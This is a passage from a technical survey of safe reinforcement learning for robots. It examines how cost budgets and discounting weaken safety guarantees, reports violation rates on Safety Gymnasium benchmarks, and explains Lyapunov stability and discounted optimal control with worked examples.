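where c_k is the cost at step k. Because costs are never negative, the total stays within the budget exactly when c_k ≤ z_k at every step. The equivalence requires the running total to include the current step. Lemma 1 in the survey by Wachi and colleagues stops the sum one step early. To see why this matters, take a budget of 1, no discounting, and a cost of 1 at the first and last steps. The sum before the last step is 1, which looks acceptable, but the episode costs 2 and the last step exceeds the remaining budget of 0.

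Wachi and colleagues use this variable to argue that limits at each step cover cumulative budgets as a special case, whether both are almost-sure or both are in expectation. In the almost-sure case, the limit at step k is what remains of that episode's budget, and in the expected case it is the average remainder under the policy in question, so a designer cannot fix either limit in advance. Fixed limits whose discounted sum is d also enforce the budget, but they rule out policies that stay within it while exceeding the limit at some step.

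Sootla and colleagues also use the remaining budget z in training. They add it to the state, so that the policy can become more careful as the budget runs out, and replace the task cost with a large penalty once z is negative. When they left z out of the state in the double-pendulum task, the policy underused its budget and performed worse. In the simpler task of swinging up a single pendulum, no test trajectory of their method exceeded the budget, while the Lagrangian methods and CPO each had some that did. Their tests don't establish the safety with probability one that they describe, because they ran 100 trajectories for each trained policy, and 100 runs without a violation are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a violation rate of up to 3%. On the more complex Safety Gym tasks, a few trajectories did exceed the budget.

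### What discounting does to the guarantee

With a cost discount of 0.99, a violation at step 500 has a weight of only 0.0066. Discounting by γ is equivalent to ending the episode with probability 1 − γ after every step. At γ = 0.99, such an episode lasts 100 steps on average and has a 0.66% chance of reaching step 500. A discounted constraint therefore guarantees little for a robot that has to run for an hour.

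Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated tasks, has a standard cost budget of 25. If each unsafe step costs 1 and γ is 0.99, a policy can stay safe for its first 138 steps and then be unsafe at every later step, at a discounted cost of just under 25. The remaining-budget variable z permits the same behavior. Each safe step divides z by 0.99, so z grows from 25 to 100 over those 138 steps, which is enough to cover a violation at every step from then on. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) converts a budget d into a limit of d(1 − γ) per step, which here permits a discount-weighted average of one unsafe step in four. Benchmark scores usually add up costs without discounting, which avoids this problem in evaluation but not in training. Sootla and colleagues avoided it in training too by setting the cost discount to 1.

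Paternain and colleagues proved that if the expected discounted number of unsafe steps is at most γᴺδ, the trajectory is safe up to step N with probability at least 1 − δ. For γ = 0.99, N = 500 and δ = 1%, this allows an expected discounted count of only 0.000066, and the guarantee does not extend beyond step 500.

In November 2026, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how much of the guarantee is lost when a designer keeps the undiscounted limit on average risk but discounts the costs. For an episode of T + 1 steps, their constraint requires the discounted number of unsafe steps to average at most δ/(T + 1) times the sum of the discount weights. Without discounting, the union bound then gives a probability of at least 1 − δ that the whole episode is safe. With discounting, an unsafe step may count as little as γᵀ,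 so the actual number of unsafe steps can be up to γ⁻ᵀ times the discounted number. The guarantee weakens to

P(safe throughout) ≥ 1 − δκ, where κ = (1 + γ⁻¹ + … + γ⁻ᵀ)/(T + 1).

The factor κ is 1 without discounting and about 30 for γ = 0.99 and 500 steps. With δ = 0.1, the bound is then about 1 − 3 = −2, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee can in fact fail, because a policy that violates the constraint at the last step of every episode has a discounted cost of 0.0066, well below the permitted 0.0199. Dividing δ by κ in the constraint restores the original guarantee but makes the limit about thirty times stricter.

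These settings come from the humanoid experiments in the same study, which used 10-second episodes with 50 actions per second, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1. For the drone experiments, with 100 actions per second and δ = 0.05, κ is about 2,300. Mestres and colleagues kept the discount because training worked better with it, and they acknowledge that their experiments do not meet all of their theory's assumptions. They also used a smoothed cost that rises near the edge of the safe set, which discourages close approaches but does not improve the bound.

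The method starts from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update changes the policy. When the PPO update would break a condition on the estimated constraint, the method instead takes a step that meets the condition and stays as close as possible to the update's direction. In simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl under limits such as keeping its base at least 0.4 metres high while squatting. It violated the limits less often than a robot trained with plain PPO. For squatting, the method was also safer than CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO. PPO with a well-chosen penalty did about as well, as the result on fixed weights would suggest, but the right penalty varied from task to task.

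The policies then ran on the physical humanoid and on a small Crazyflie drone without further training, and the drone avoided moving obstacles. These runs show that the policies transfer to hardware, but they do not establish a violation rate. The guarantee is also vacuous for these settings, so the evidence that the policies are safe comes from the simulated tests.

### Safety during training and after it

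Constraints also differ in when they have to hold. On a physical robot, unlike in a simulator, violations during training matter too. Wachi and colleagues surveyed algorithms and recorded whether each has a proven safety guarantee during training, after convergence, or both. Of the algorithms that learn by acting on the system under an expected cumulative budget, two thirds, including CPO and Lagrangian PPO, have no proven guarantee. All but one of the rest have a guarantee only after convergence. Guarantees during training are more common when the constraint applies at each step. Sootla and colleagues point out that methods based on control theory typically need extra knowledge, such as part of the model or a policy that is already safe.

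A guarantee after convergence applies to the policy that training would eventually reach, but engineers deploy whatever policy exists when training stops. Learning from previously collected data avoids violations during training because the program never acts on the system, but this alone does not make the resulting policy safe to deploy.

Mestres and colleagues prove that if the initial policy meets the constraint, then with high probability every later policy during training meets it up to a margin. The margin depends on estimation errors and shrinks as each update uses more trajectories. This guarantee limits the expected cost of each intermediate policy, but the robot may still fall in any single training run.

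Final scores can also hide violations during training. Tomilin and colleagues compared four constrained algorithms on a task in which a simulated humanoid must keep below a speed limit. All four finished within the cost budget of 25, but three had exceeded it earlier. One of these, P3O, which adds a growing penalty for excess cost, exceeded the budget by more than 25 on average over the whole of training. The fourth algorithm, FOCOPS, never exceeded the budget but barely learned the task.

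### When an average budget is the right specification

An average budget is appropriate if costs add up across episodes and savings in one can offset excesses in another, as with wear on a fleet of machines or a factory's annual energy bill. A manager who replaces bearings after a certain total load doesn't care which shift produced it. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) accept average budgets for wear and resource use but reject them for collisions, because a hundred safe trips do not compensate for hitting a pedestrian on the next.

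The example given of a suitable resource, the battery of a robot that must finish its mission before the charge runs out, is less convincing. If the battery holds 100 watt-hours and missions need 60 or 130 with equal probability, the average of 95 is within the budget, but half the missions fail. Charge left over from one mission does not help another that has already stopped, so this case needs an almost-sure cumulative budget or a chance constraint on each mission.

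An almost-sure constraint is the natural choice for collisions if the disturbances have known bounds. Otherwise, it can be unattainable. If the disturbance in the running example were normally distributed, the state could leave the constraint set at any step, and no policy could reduce the probability of this to zero. A joint chance constraint is then the realistic option, and δ should reflect how often the system will run, because a 1% risk per episode means an average of ten episodes with a violation in a thousand.

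### Violation rates on current benchmarks

Wagner and colleagues measured how often policies avoid all violations. They trained policies with eleven algorithms on the harder tasks in Safety Gymnasium, setting the budget to zero for algorithms that take one. In the Point Goal task, a simple robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards. The table gives results for six of the algorithms, averaged over five training runs. TRPO is a predecessor of PPO, C-TRPO and CUP are other constrained methods, and SB-TRPO is the algorithm Wagner and colleagues propose.

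| Algorithm | Episodes with a violation | Average cost per episode | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 85% | 110 | 7.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 53% | 42 | 2.8 |
| SB-TRPO | 32% | 18 | 2.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 21% | 17 | 0.11 |
| CPO | 14% | 9.3 | −1.5 |
| C-TRPO | 12% | 8.7 | −2.5 |

Four of the six algorithms have an average cost below 25, so they would count as safe under the usual budget, although they violate the constraint in 12% to 32% of episodes. SB-TRPO episodes with a violation have an average cost of about 56, so these policies are more like the policy with rare, long violations than the one with a single unsafe step in every episode. The two safest algorithms have negative rewards, which in this task means the robot tended to move away from its goals. SB-TRPO is the safest algorithm in the table that still makes substantial progress.

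Results were better on easier tasks. On Hopper Velocity, where a one-legged robot must stay below a speed limit, SB-TRPO and CPO avoided violations in essentially every episode and still earned high rewards.

Violations can become much more common when the budget is positive. When Wagner and colleagues raised the budget from 0 to 15, the share of violation-free episodes for CPO on a swimming task fell from 99% to 0.1%. CPO exceeded the speed limit slightly in nearly every episode, which the constraint allowed. Its average reward over all episodes stayed close to zero when episodes with a violation were counted as zero.

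The benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, from June 2026, covers eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, 24 cases in all, and calls a policy safe if its average cost is below a budget of 25. Lagrangian PPO passed in 96% of cases, FOCOPS in 83% and P3O in 71%, compared with 12% for PPO without constraints. However, Lagrangian PPO rarely earned high rewards, and it had the best reward among the safe policies in only 2 cases. A PPO version of the method by Sootla and colleagues, which aims at almost-sure safety, passed in only 25%. Each percentage is a share of the 24 cases, so it does not show how many episodes were free of violations. On two of the easiest tasks, the budget had no effect because even unconstrained PPO stayed within it.

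An alternative to budgets is shielding, in which a second program overrides actions it predicts to be unsafe. In tests on Safety Gym, *RECREG* (2026) found relatively low violation rates for two shielding methods. A Lagrangian method violated the constraints more often but earned higher rewards, and an unconstrained algorithm earned the highest rewards.

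## Stability: what it means to settle at a target

Stability combines staying close to the target with converging to it, and neither property implies the other. In the definitions below, the target is at 0 and |x| is the distance from it. These definitions assume the target is an equilibrium of the closed loop, so a system that starts there stays there.

### Staying close and converging

Lyapunov stability, named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is the requirement of staying close. Gao, Kong and Clarke (2018), in *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, write it as a chain of quantifiers, which in discrete time becomes:

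for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |x_k| < ε for every start with |x₀| < δ and every step k ≥ 0.

A target is stable if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every trajectory starting within δ of the target stays within ε of it at all later times. The choice of δ may depend on ε, but not on the starting point or the time. Stability is hard to refute by simulation because a trajectory that starts at a distance of 0.01 and exceeds the tolerance rules out only values of δ above 0.01, and a smaller δ may still work.

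Attractivity is the requirement of converging: x_k approaches 0 as k grows, for every start within some fixed distance. Asymptotic stability combines the two, and Korda uses this definition for loops with neural networks. Exponential stability adds a speed. It requires constants C > 0 and α < 1 with

|x_k| ≤ C αᵏ |x₀|.

In the running example, the policy u = −sat(1.8x) gives |x_k| = 0.2ᵏ|x₀| when x₀ is within 5/9 of the target, so it is exponentially stable there with C = 1 and α = 0.2. The policy u = −sat(x) is stable but not attractive, because it leaves every state between −1 and 1 where it is. With u = −x − x³, the loop near the target is x⁺ = x − x³, which is asymptotically but not exponentially stable. Starting from 0.5, this loop is still about 0.07 from the target after 100 steps, whereas u = −sat(1.8x) brings the state within 0.02 of the target in two.

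Each property is local if it holds for all starting points in some neighbourhood of the target, and global if it holds for all starting points. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) also lists an intermediate version, stability "in the large", which covers a set of starting points fixed in advance. Usage varies, so the meaning of a "global stability" claim depends on the definition used. For example, *The birth of the global stability theory* (2021) applies the term to any system whose trajectories all tend to its equilibria, whether or not they stay close on the way.

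### Convergence to an unstable target

It may seem that a target which attracts every trajectory must be stable. A system in the plane due to the mathematician Vinograd is the standard counterexample:

ẋ = (x²(y − x) + y⁵)/D, ẏ = y²(y − 2x)/D, with D = (x² + y²)(1 + (x² + y²)²).

Both rates are 0 at the origin, and every trajectory converges to it. But a trajectory that starts at (0, 0.001) first climbs to a height of about 0.8, then bends to the right and falls back, reaching a distance of more than 0.9 from the origin along the way. A trajectory that starts at (0, 0.000001) makes an equally large excursion, only later. If the customer names a tolerance of 0.5, the engineer therefore can't name a starting distance small enough to guarantee it. A robot with such dynamics would always return to its posture, but might swing far from it after the slightest touch.

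The cause is a loop, a trajectory that emerges from the equilibrium and returns to it. Espín Buendía and Jiménez Lopéz (2017), in *A topological classification of plane polynomial systems*, prove that in the plane a globally attracting equilibrium is unstable exactly when such loops exist. They also give an explicit polynomial example, so the instability does not depend on the fractions in Vinograd's equations.

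A discontinuous policy can produce the effect in discrete time, even in the running example. Let u = 0.5 − 2x when x is within 0.25 of the target but not at it, and u = −sat(2x) otherwise. From any start between −1 and 1, the state then reaches exactly 0 in finitely many steps. But if it starts within 0.25 of 0, and not at 0 itself, it first moves to 0.5.

Test runs can miss instability of this kind. *Unstable Attractors*, a paper on networks of oscillators, describes a map on the interval from 0 to 1 that sends every state from 2/3 upwards straight to 1/2, where it stays. Someone who tested only those starts would see every run converge. Yet a state at 0.49 or 0.51 moves away from 1/2 and ends at 0, so even the slightest disturbance after arrival would drive the state away from 1/2.

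### The region of attraction

The region of attraction is the set of initial states from which trajectories converge to the target. For u = −sat(1.8x), it is the open interval (−1, 1). The points −1 and 1 are equilibria. No policy has a larger region of attraction, because none can bring a state at ±1 or beyond back to the target.

A target cannot be globally asymptotically stable if the system has a second equilibrium, because a trajectory that starts at the second equilibrium never reaches the target (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018, *Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems*). A hinged pendulum has two equilibria, hanging down and standing up, so neither can be globally asymptotically stable without control.

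In practice, the region where a stability property holds matters as much as the property itself. A local claim means only that the property holds in some neighbourhood of the target, which could be smaller than the sensor error. Performance can also get worse towards the edge of the region. In the running example, each closed interval inside (−1, 1) has its own constant C for exponential stability, but no single C works for the whole region, because a trajectory that starts close enough to 1 can stay near it for an arbitrarily long time.

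### Disturbances and practical stability

Asymptotic stability describes a loop without disturbances. Input-to-state stability extends it to loops with them. *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory* (2024) credits the notion to a 1989 paper by the control theorist Eduardo Sontag. The discrete-time version in *An Excursion-Theoretic Approach to Stability of Discrete-Time Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2009) requires

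|x_k| ≤ β(|x₀|, k) + largest value of γ(|w|).

The function β grows with the starting distance and decays to zero over time, while γ is zero without a disturbance and grows with its size. The effect of the starting point therefore dies out, and the remaining distance from the target is bounded by γ. Without disturbances, the inequality reduces to global asymptotic stability.

Within 5/9 of the target, the running example becomes x⁺ = 0.2x + w. Each disturbance shrinks to a fifth at every later step, so the total effect is at most (1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …) times the largest one, and

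|x_k| ≤ 0.2ᵏ|x₀| + 1.25 · max|w|.

The loop satisfies only a local version of the definition, because the bound fails for starts outside the region of attraction and for large disturbances. When |w| ≤ 0.1, the bound holds for all starts strictly between −0.9 and 0.9. The distance from the state to the nearer of these two endpoints at least doubles at every step until the state is within 5/9 of the target. The state then converges to the interval from −0.125 to 0.125.

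If w is 0.1 at every step, the state converges to 0.125 instead of 0, so asymptotic stability fails. The system is still practically stable, which means that trajectories converge to a neighbourhood of the target and stay near it. A claim of practical stability should state the size of that neighbourhood, because convergence to within 0.125 of the target is useful when the limit is 1.5 but would not be if the limit were 0.1. For a disturbance bound d below 4/9, this policy keeps the final distance from the target within 1.25d. Above 4/9, the worst disturbance can drive the state away wherever it starts, although a better policy can keep the state in a bounded interval for d up to 0.5.

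A paper's title does not always show which kind of stability it proves. *A reinforcement learning method with closed-loop stability guarantee* (2020) proves practical semi-global stabilisation for a controller that holds each action constant between samples. This means that the designer can choose settings to handle any bounded set of starting states and achieve any desired final accuracy, but no single choice works for every set and accuracy. Disturbances with a known probability distribution require stochastic versions of these definitions.

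### Lyapunov functions

Checking the definitions directly would mean following infinitely many trajectories forever. A Lyapunov function replaces this task with a condition on single steps. It is a continuous function V with

- V(0) = 0,
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in a neighbourhood of the target, and
- V(x⁺) ≤ V(x) throughout that neighbourhood.

If such a function exists and the closed loop is continuous, the target is stable. If V also decreases strictly everywhere except at the target, the target is asymptotically stable. In the running example, V(x) = |x| works on (−1, 1), because |x⁺| is either 0.2|x| or 2|x| − 1, and both are smaller than |x|.

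To prove stability, take a tolerance ε small enough that all states within ε of the target lie in the neighbourhood. The loop is continuous and keeps the target fixed, so there is a smaller distance r such that one step from any state within r of the target ends within ε of it. Let m be the smallest value of V on the shell of states between r and ε from the target, which is positive because V is continuous and positive there. V is close to 0 near the target, so there is a distance δ below r such that V < m at every state within δ. If a trajectory starts within δ, its next state is within ε and still has V < m, because V doesn't increase. That state can't be in the shell, so it is within r. The same argument applies to every later step, so the trajectory stays within ε of the target.

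The shell is necessary because a discrete-time trajectory can jump over a sphere and land where V is small again. The proof by Bof and colleagues uses only the smallest value of V on the sphere, which is enough in continuous time, where a trajectory has to cross the sphere to get out. Their theorem is correct, but the proof needs the extra step of using a shell.

To prove convergence, suppose V decreases strictly. Its values along the trajectory fall but never go below 0, so they approach some limit c. If c were positive, the trajectory would stay in a closed, bounded set that excludes the target. On that set the drop V(x) − V(x⁺) is continuous and positive, so it has a smallest value g > 0. After enough drops of at least g, V would be negative, which is impossible. So c = 0, and the state converges to the target.

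Korda requires a slightly stronger condition, that V drop by at least |x|² at each step, which makes the proof shorter. Summing these drops shows that the squared distances along the whole trajectory add up to at most V(x₀), so they must tend to zero.

V sometimes fails to decrease strictly even when a system settles at its target. For example, the energy of a hanging pendulum with friction does not fall at the instant the bob reverses direction. A theorem by LaSalle, which Bof and colleagues state for discrete time, covers such cases. It requires only that V never increases and that no trajectory other than the target itself stays forever where V is constant. A related function can prove instability. Under the weak policy u = −sat(0.9x), |x| grows by a tenth at every step near the target, so trajectories leave the area around the target however close to it they start.

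A Lyapunov function also yields part of the region of attraction. If the set where V ≤ c is bounded and lies inside the area where V strictly decreases, trajectories that start in the set stay there and converge to the target. With V = |x|, these sets are the intervals [−c, c] for all c < 1, which together fill the region of attraction. In higher dimensions, a quadratic V gives ellipsoids, which usually cover only part of the region.

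### When a Lyapunov function must exist

A failed search for a Lyapunov function could mean that the loop is unstable or that the search was poor. Converse theorems establish when such a function exists. Vinograd's system has none, because a Lyapunov function would prove stability and the system's equilibrium is unstable, even though all trajectories converge to it. *Converging outer approximations to global attractors using semidefinite programming* (2020) makes the same point about unstable attractors in general.

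Bof and colleagues prove a converse for exponential stability. If the loop is continuously differentiable near the target and satisfies |x_k| ≤ Cαᵏ|x₀| there, the sum of squared distances over the next N states,

V(x) = |x₀|² + |x₁|² + … + |x_{N−1}|², with x₀ = x,

is a Lyapunov function for large enough N. Moving one step along the trajectory removes the first term and adds |x_N|², so V changes by |x_N|² − |x₀|². This is negative once C²α²ᴺ is below 1. A ReLU network has kinks and is not differentiable everywhere, but the proof uses differentiability only to limit how fast the loop can change with the state, and a ReLU network provides such a limit too.

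Kellett traces the main converse results for asymptotic stability of differential equations to the 1950s. Jaroslav Kurzweil and José Luis Massera submitted similar proofs in 1955. They assumed a continuous right-hand side and convergence that is uniform over starting times, and obtained an infinitely differentiable V. The uniformity is automatic when the dynamics do not change with time. In discrete time, under mild conditions on the dynamics, a smooth Lyapunov function exists exactly when the stability survives sufficiently small perturbations. It always does when the closed loop is continuous, so an asymptotically stable loop with continuous dynamics and a ReLU policy has a smooth Lyapunov function. With a discontinuous policy, arbitrarily small errors may destroy the stability, in which case no continuous Lyapunov function exists. The converse for stability alone is weaker, because some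 stable systems with time-independent dynamics have only Lyapunov functions that change with time.

These theorems give little help in finding a Lyapunov function, because they construct it from the trajectories that it should save us from computing. They also don't guarantee that a simple one exists. Korda cites stable polynomial systems in continuous time that have no polynomial Lyapunov function. For polynomial dynamics with a neural-network policy, Korda proves that a polynomial Lyapunov function exists on any closed, bounded set, but the proof needs an assumption that does not obviously follow from exponential stability.

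### Linear and nonlinear loops

Linear systems avoid this difficulty. If the closed loop is x⁺ = Ax for a matrix A, the target is globally asymptotically stable exactly when every eigenvalue of A has absolute value below 1. (An eigenvalue is a factor by which A stretches some direction.) If the system is stable, V(x) = xᵀPx is a Lyapunov function, where P solves the linear equation AᵀPA − P = −Q for any positive definite matrix Q, such as the identity.

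For a nonlinear loop that is differentiable at the target, the same test applies to its linear approximation there. If all eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, the target is locally asymptotically stable, and if any is above 1, it is unstable. The running example has a slope of 0.2 at the target, so it passes. Reducing the actuator's maximum force from 1 to 0.01 shrinks the region of attraction from (−1, 1) to (−0.01, 0.01) but leaves the slope at 0.2, so the test does not distinguish the two cases. The test is inconclusive when the largest absolute value is exactly 1. For example, x⁺ = x − x³ is stable at 0 and x⁺ = x + x³ is not, though both have slope 1 there.

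The target can lie on a kink of a learned policy's network, where the loop has no derivative to test. Suppose a policy near the target produces x⁺ = −0.5x for positive x and x⁺ = −1.5x for negative x. The second piece alone would fail the test, but the state changes sign at every step, so every two steps multiply it by 0.75 and the target is stable. *The stability of fixed points on switching manifolds of piecewise-smooth continuous maps* (2016) proves that such a loop is exponentially stable exactly when its piecewise-linear approximation brings every nearby starting state to the target. Checking this can require more than the eigenvalues of the separate pieces.

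Away from the target, there is no general method for constructing a Lyapunov function. Vernade and colleagues describe this as hard work that has occupied thousands of papers on adaptive control. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, also find no systematic method for nonlinear systems, and train a network to act as the Lyapunov function V. A value function is another candidate, but discounting can make it fail the Lyapunov conditions. With either candidate, someone still has to check these conditions at every state, not only at sampled ones.

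### When a policy misses its target

All of these definitions require the target to be an equilibrium, and a trained network rarely makes it one exactly. In the running example, the policy has to output exactly 0 at x = 0. If training leaves an error of 0.02 in the output bias, the loop near the target becomes x⁺ = 0.2x + 0.02, which settles at 0.025. Then 0 is not asymptotically stable, although the loop behaves almost as well as before. It is accurate to say either that 0.025 is asymptotically stable or that 0 is practically stable.

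Engineers call the remaining distance a steady-state error. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) attributes it to the approximation of the policy and to finite training time. A quadratic reward does little to remove it, since an error of 0.025 lowers the reward by only 0.000625 per step. Gill and Constantiescu trained several policies on a pendulum task and plotted a sample trajectory for each. The soft actor-critic policy held the pendulum steady but noticeably away from upright, and so did LAC, an earlier method that also trains with a Lyapunov condition. Gill and Constantiescu's own method came closest to upright.

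Classical control removes such errors with an integrator, which adds up past errors and feeds the sum back. The 2022 study gave a learned controller an approximate version of this feedback and reduced the steady-state error by up to 52 per cent. *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024) puts an integral term in the reward instead. *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (2020) adds a true integrator alongside the network, which eliminates the steady-state error whatever the network's weights. The system can come to rest only when the error is zero, because any remaining error would keep changing the sum.

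The argument assumes that the system does come to rest. With the sum of past errors as a second state variable s and a feedback gain q, the flawed loop becomes

x⁺ = 0.2x − qs + 0.02, s⁺ = s + x.

For q = 0.1, the eigenvalues are about 0.85 and 0.36, so the state converges to exactly 0. For q = 1, they have absolute value 1.1, so the loop is unstable. An integrator can therefore remove the offset or make the loop unstable, depending on its gain.

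### Cycles, moving references and goal regions

Walking has no resting point, since the legs repeat a cycle. The natural requirement is orbital stability, which replaces the distance to a point with the distance to the whole cycle. Kellett gives an example in which the origin is an unstable equilibrium and the circle of radius 1 attracts every other trajectory. In terms of the radius ρ and the angle θ, it is

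ρ̇ = ρ(1 − ρ²), θ̇ = −1.

The effect of a push away from the circle dies out, but a push along it permanently shifts the timing of the motion. Two trajectories that start at opposite points on the circle therefore stay opposite. This is usually acceptable for a walking robot, because a stumble that delays its steps by half a second does no harm if the gait recovers. Lyapunov functions still apply, with V equal to zero on the cycle and positive elsewhere.

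When timing matters, the target becomes a reference trajectory r_k, and stability concerns the error x_k − r_k. Gill and Constantiescu trained a quadrotor using this error. Its 13 state variables were errors in position, orientation, velocity and angular velocity, and the reference came from a recorded flight, so the quadrotor could follow it in principle. A reference chosen without considering the dynamics may be impossible to follow. In the running example, holding the state at 1.2 would take a push of −1.2, which exceeds the limit.

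Contraction, or incremental stability, requires the distance between any two trajectories to go to zero, without needing a reference. *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (2025) uses a version in which the remaining distance depends on the difference between the two input sequences. The distance may grow at first. In the running example, trajectories from 0.9 and 0.8 start 0.1 apart, and the distance then becomes 0.2, 0.4, 0.16 and 0.032. Contraction suits a policy that must respond consistently to commands not known in advance, but not a walking robot with an unforced gait, because two trajectories at different phases of the gait cycle never converge.

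Many tasks specify neither a point nor a path. The reward for the Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, favours speed and does not prescribe a motion. If a task has a set of acceptable outcomes, a designer can use a reach-and-stay condition, which requires every trajectory from the starting set to enter a goal set by a given step and never leave. In the running example with |w| ≤ 0.1, trajectories that start within 0.8 of the target are at most 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.14 away after one, two, three and four steps, so they all reach the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 by the third step and stay there. This claim does not require an equilibrium and remains true if the policy is slightly off at the target. If a task has no acceptable region, such as running as fast as possible, it may be worth claiming only safety, not stability.

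### Stable training and stable closed loops

In reinforcement learning, "stability" often refers to training, which is stable if the network's weights or the policy's scores settle instead of fluctuating or diverging. *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows* (2021) applies input-to-state stability to training, with the policy's parameters as the state and errors in the gradient as the disturbance.

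Training can converge without making the closed loop stable. If training in the running example converged to the weak policy u = −sat(0.9x), the state would still move away from the target. Conversely, the weights might fluctuate forever between u = −1.5x and u = −2.5x near the target, yet each of these policies halves the distance to the target at every step.

*KCRL* (2022), which restricts training to policies that satisfy a Lyapunov condition, points out that standard reinforcement learning does not require a stable closed loop and discourages instability only because it scores poorly on the training objective. A policy can therefore become unstable and halt training, and even a successful run does not guarantee that the trained loop is stable. *Stabilization Learning* (2026) proposes making closed-loop stability the main objective of learning and optimal performance a secondary one.

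## Why an optimal policy can be unstable: the effect of discounting

Many training methods estimate a value function alongside the policy. If that function were also a Lyapunov function, training would produce a stability proof along with the policy. The optimal value function usually is a Lyapunov function in problems without discounting. With discounting, this no longer holds in general, and when the discount factor γ is small, the optimal policy itself can be unstable. The literature on this question uses costs instead of rewards, so V(x) here is the smallest total cost from state x.

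### Without discounting, the value falls at every step

Let ℓ(x, u) be the cost of one step, and suppose that some policy reaches the target at finite total cost. With γ = 1, the total cost from x under the optimal policy is the cost of the present step plus the total from the next state. Hence

V(x⁺) − V(x) = −ℓ(x, u).

If every state other than the target has a positive cost, V falls at each step by the cost of that step. V is then a Lyapunov function, provided it is continuous.

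Suppose the system is x⁺ = 2x + u, with cost x² + u² at each step and, for now, no limit on u. The optimal total cost from x is V(x) = 4.236x². From x = 1, the optimal action is u = −1.618, which costs 3.618 and leads to x = 0.382. The value of V there is 0.618, which is V(1) minus the cost of the step, or 4.236 − 3.618.

The cost has to penalize the motion that the designer wants to prevent. If the cost were u² alone, doing nothing would be optimal and the state would keep doubling, even without discounting. Control theorists exclude such cases with a detectability condition, which roughly means that the cost cannot stay small while the state is far from the target.

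### What the value function proves when γ is below 1

With discounting, the Bellman equation is V(x) = ℓ(x, u) + γV(x⁺), and rearranging it gives

V(x⁺) − V(x) = [(1 − γ)V(x) − ℓ(x, u)]/γ.

So V falls only if the present cost exceeds (1 − γ)V(x). This threshold is a weighted average of the present and all future costs, with weights (1 − γ)γᵏ that add up to 1. A policy whose costs rise steadily therefore fails the condition, but it can still be optimal because discounting gives little weight to costs far in the future.

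For linear systems with quadratic costs, a change of variables shows exactly what V does prove. Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, multiply the state and action at step k by γ^{k/2}. Squaring these scaled variables produces the factor γᵏ, so the discounted problem for x⁺ = Ax + Bu becomes an undiscounted problem for

x̂⁺ = √γ(Ax̂ + Bû).

V is a Lyapunov function for this scaled loop. The real state can grow by any factor below 1/√γ per step while the scaled state shrinks.

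A finite discounted cost is therefore weak evidence of stability. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a linear policy with added noise has a finite discounted cost exactly when the scaled loop is stable. At γ = 0.99, the state can still grow by almost 0.5% per step, or about twelvefold over 500 steps.

### The running example, solved for every γ

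For x⁺ = 2x + u, try V(x) = Px². The Bellman equation becomes

Px² = min over u of { x² + u² + γP(2x + u)² }.

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −2γPx/(1 + γP), so the closed loop is

x⁺ = 2x/(1 + γP).

Substituting this action back gives P = 1 + 4γP/(1 + γP), or

γP² + (1 − 5γ)P − 1 = 0.

This is the scalar form of the Riccati equation, which determines the optimal cost in linear-quadratic problems. The table uses its positive root.

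| γ | P | Optimal policy | Real loop multiplies x by | Scaled loop multiplies x by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.24 | u = −0.62x | 1.38 | 0.62 |
| 1/3 | 3 | u = −x | 1 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 | 4 | u = −1.5x | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 4.16 | u = −1.58x | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 4.24 | u = −1.62x | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The optimal policy is stable for γ above 1/3 and unstable below. At γ = 0.2 the state grows by 38% per step and the cost by 91%, but each step counts only a fifth as much as the one before, so the discounted sum is finite. The stable policy u = −1.8x has a discounted cost of 4.27x², nearly twice the optimum of 2.24x². Better training would not remove this instability, because it would bring the policy closer to the unstable optimum.

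The quadratic equation also has a negative root, which satisfies the Bellman equation but cannot be a total of non-negative costs. At γ = 0.9, it gives a closed loop that multiplies x by 2.63 at each step. The product of the two roots' multipliers is always 1/γ, which is greater than 1, so at most one multiplier can be below 1. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) proves the same for continuous time: at most one solution of the Bellman equation for a discounted linear-quadratic problem gives a stable loop. The paper also remarks that a stable solution exists only if discounting is slow enough, but this applies to systems that are unstable without control.

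### Testing stability with the value function

If the system matrices are known, the eigenvalues of the closed loop show whether it is stable. In *Discounted LQR*, De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025) study tests based on V because a learning method may estimate V and use it to certify stability. They write the cost as xᵀQx + uᵀRu, the optimal policy as u = Kx and its value as xᵀPx. Below, M ≻ 0 means that xᵀMx is positive for every nonzero x.

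A common test is

Q + (γ − 1)P ≻ 0.

The condition Q + (γ − 1)P ≻ 0 is sufficient because it makes the state's share of the present cost exceed (1 − γ)V on its own. In the running example it becomes 1 + (γ − 1)P > 0, which holds only for γ above 0.75, so it fails for every stable policy with γ between 1/3 and 0.75. Adding the cost of the action gives KᵀRK + Q + (γ − 1)P ≻ 0, which holds exactly when V decreases along the real loop. For a system with one state variable, this is equivalent to stability, because Px² decreases exactly when |x| does.

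With more state variables the two can differ widely. The 2025 paper gives an example with

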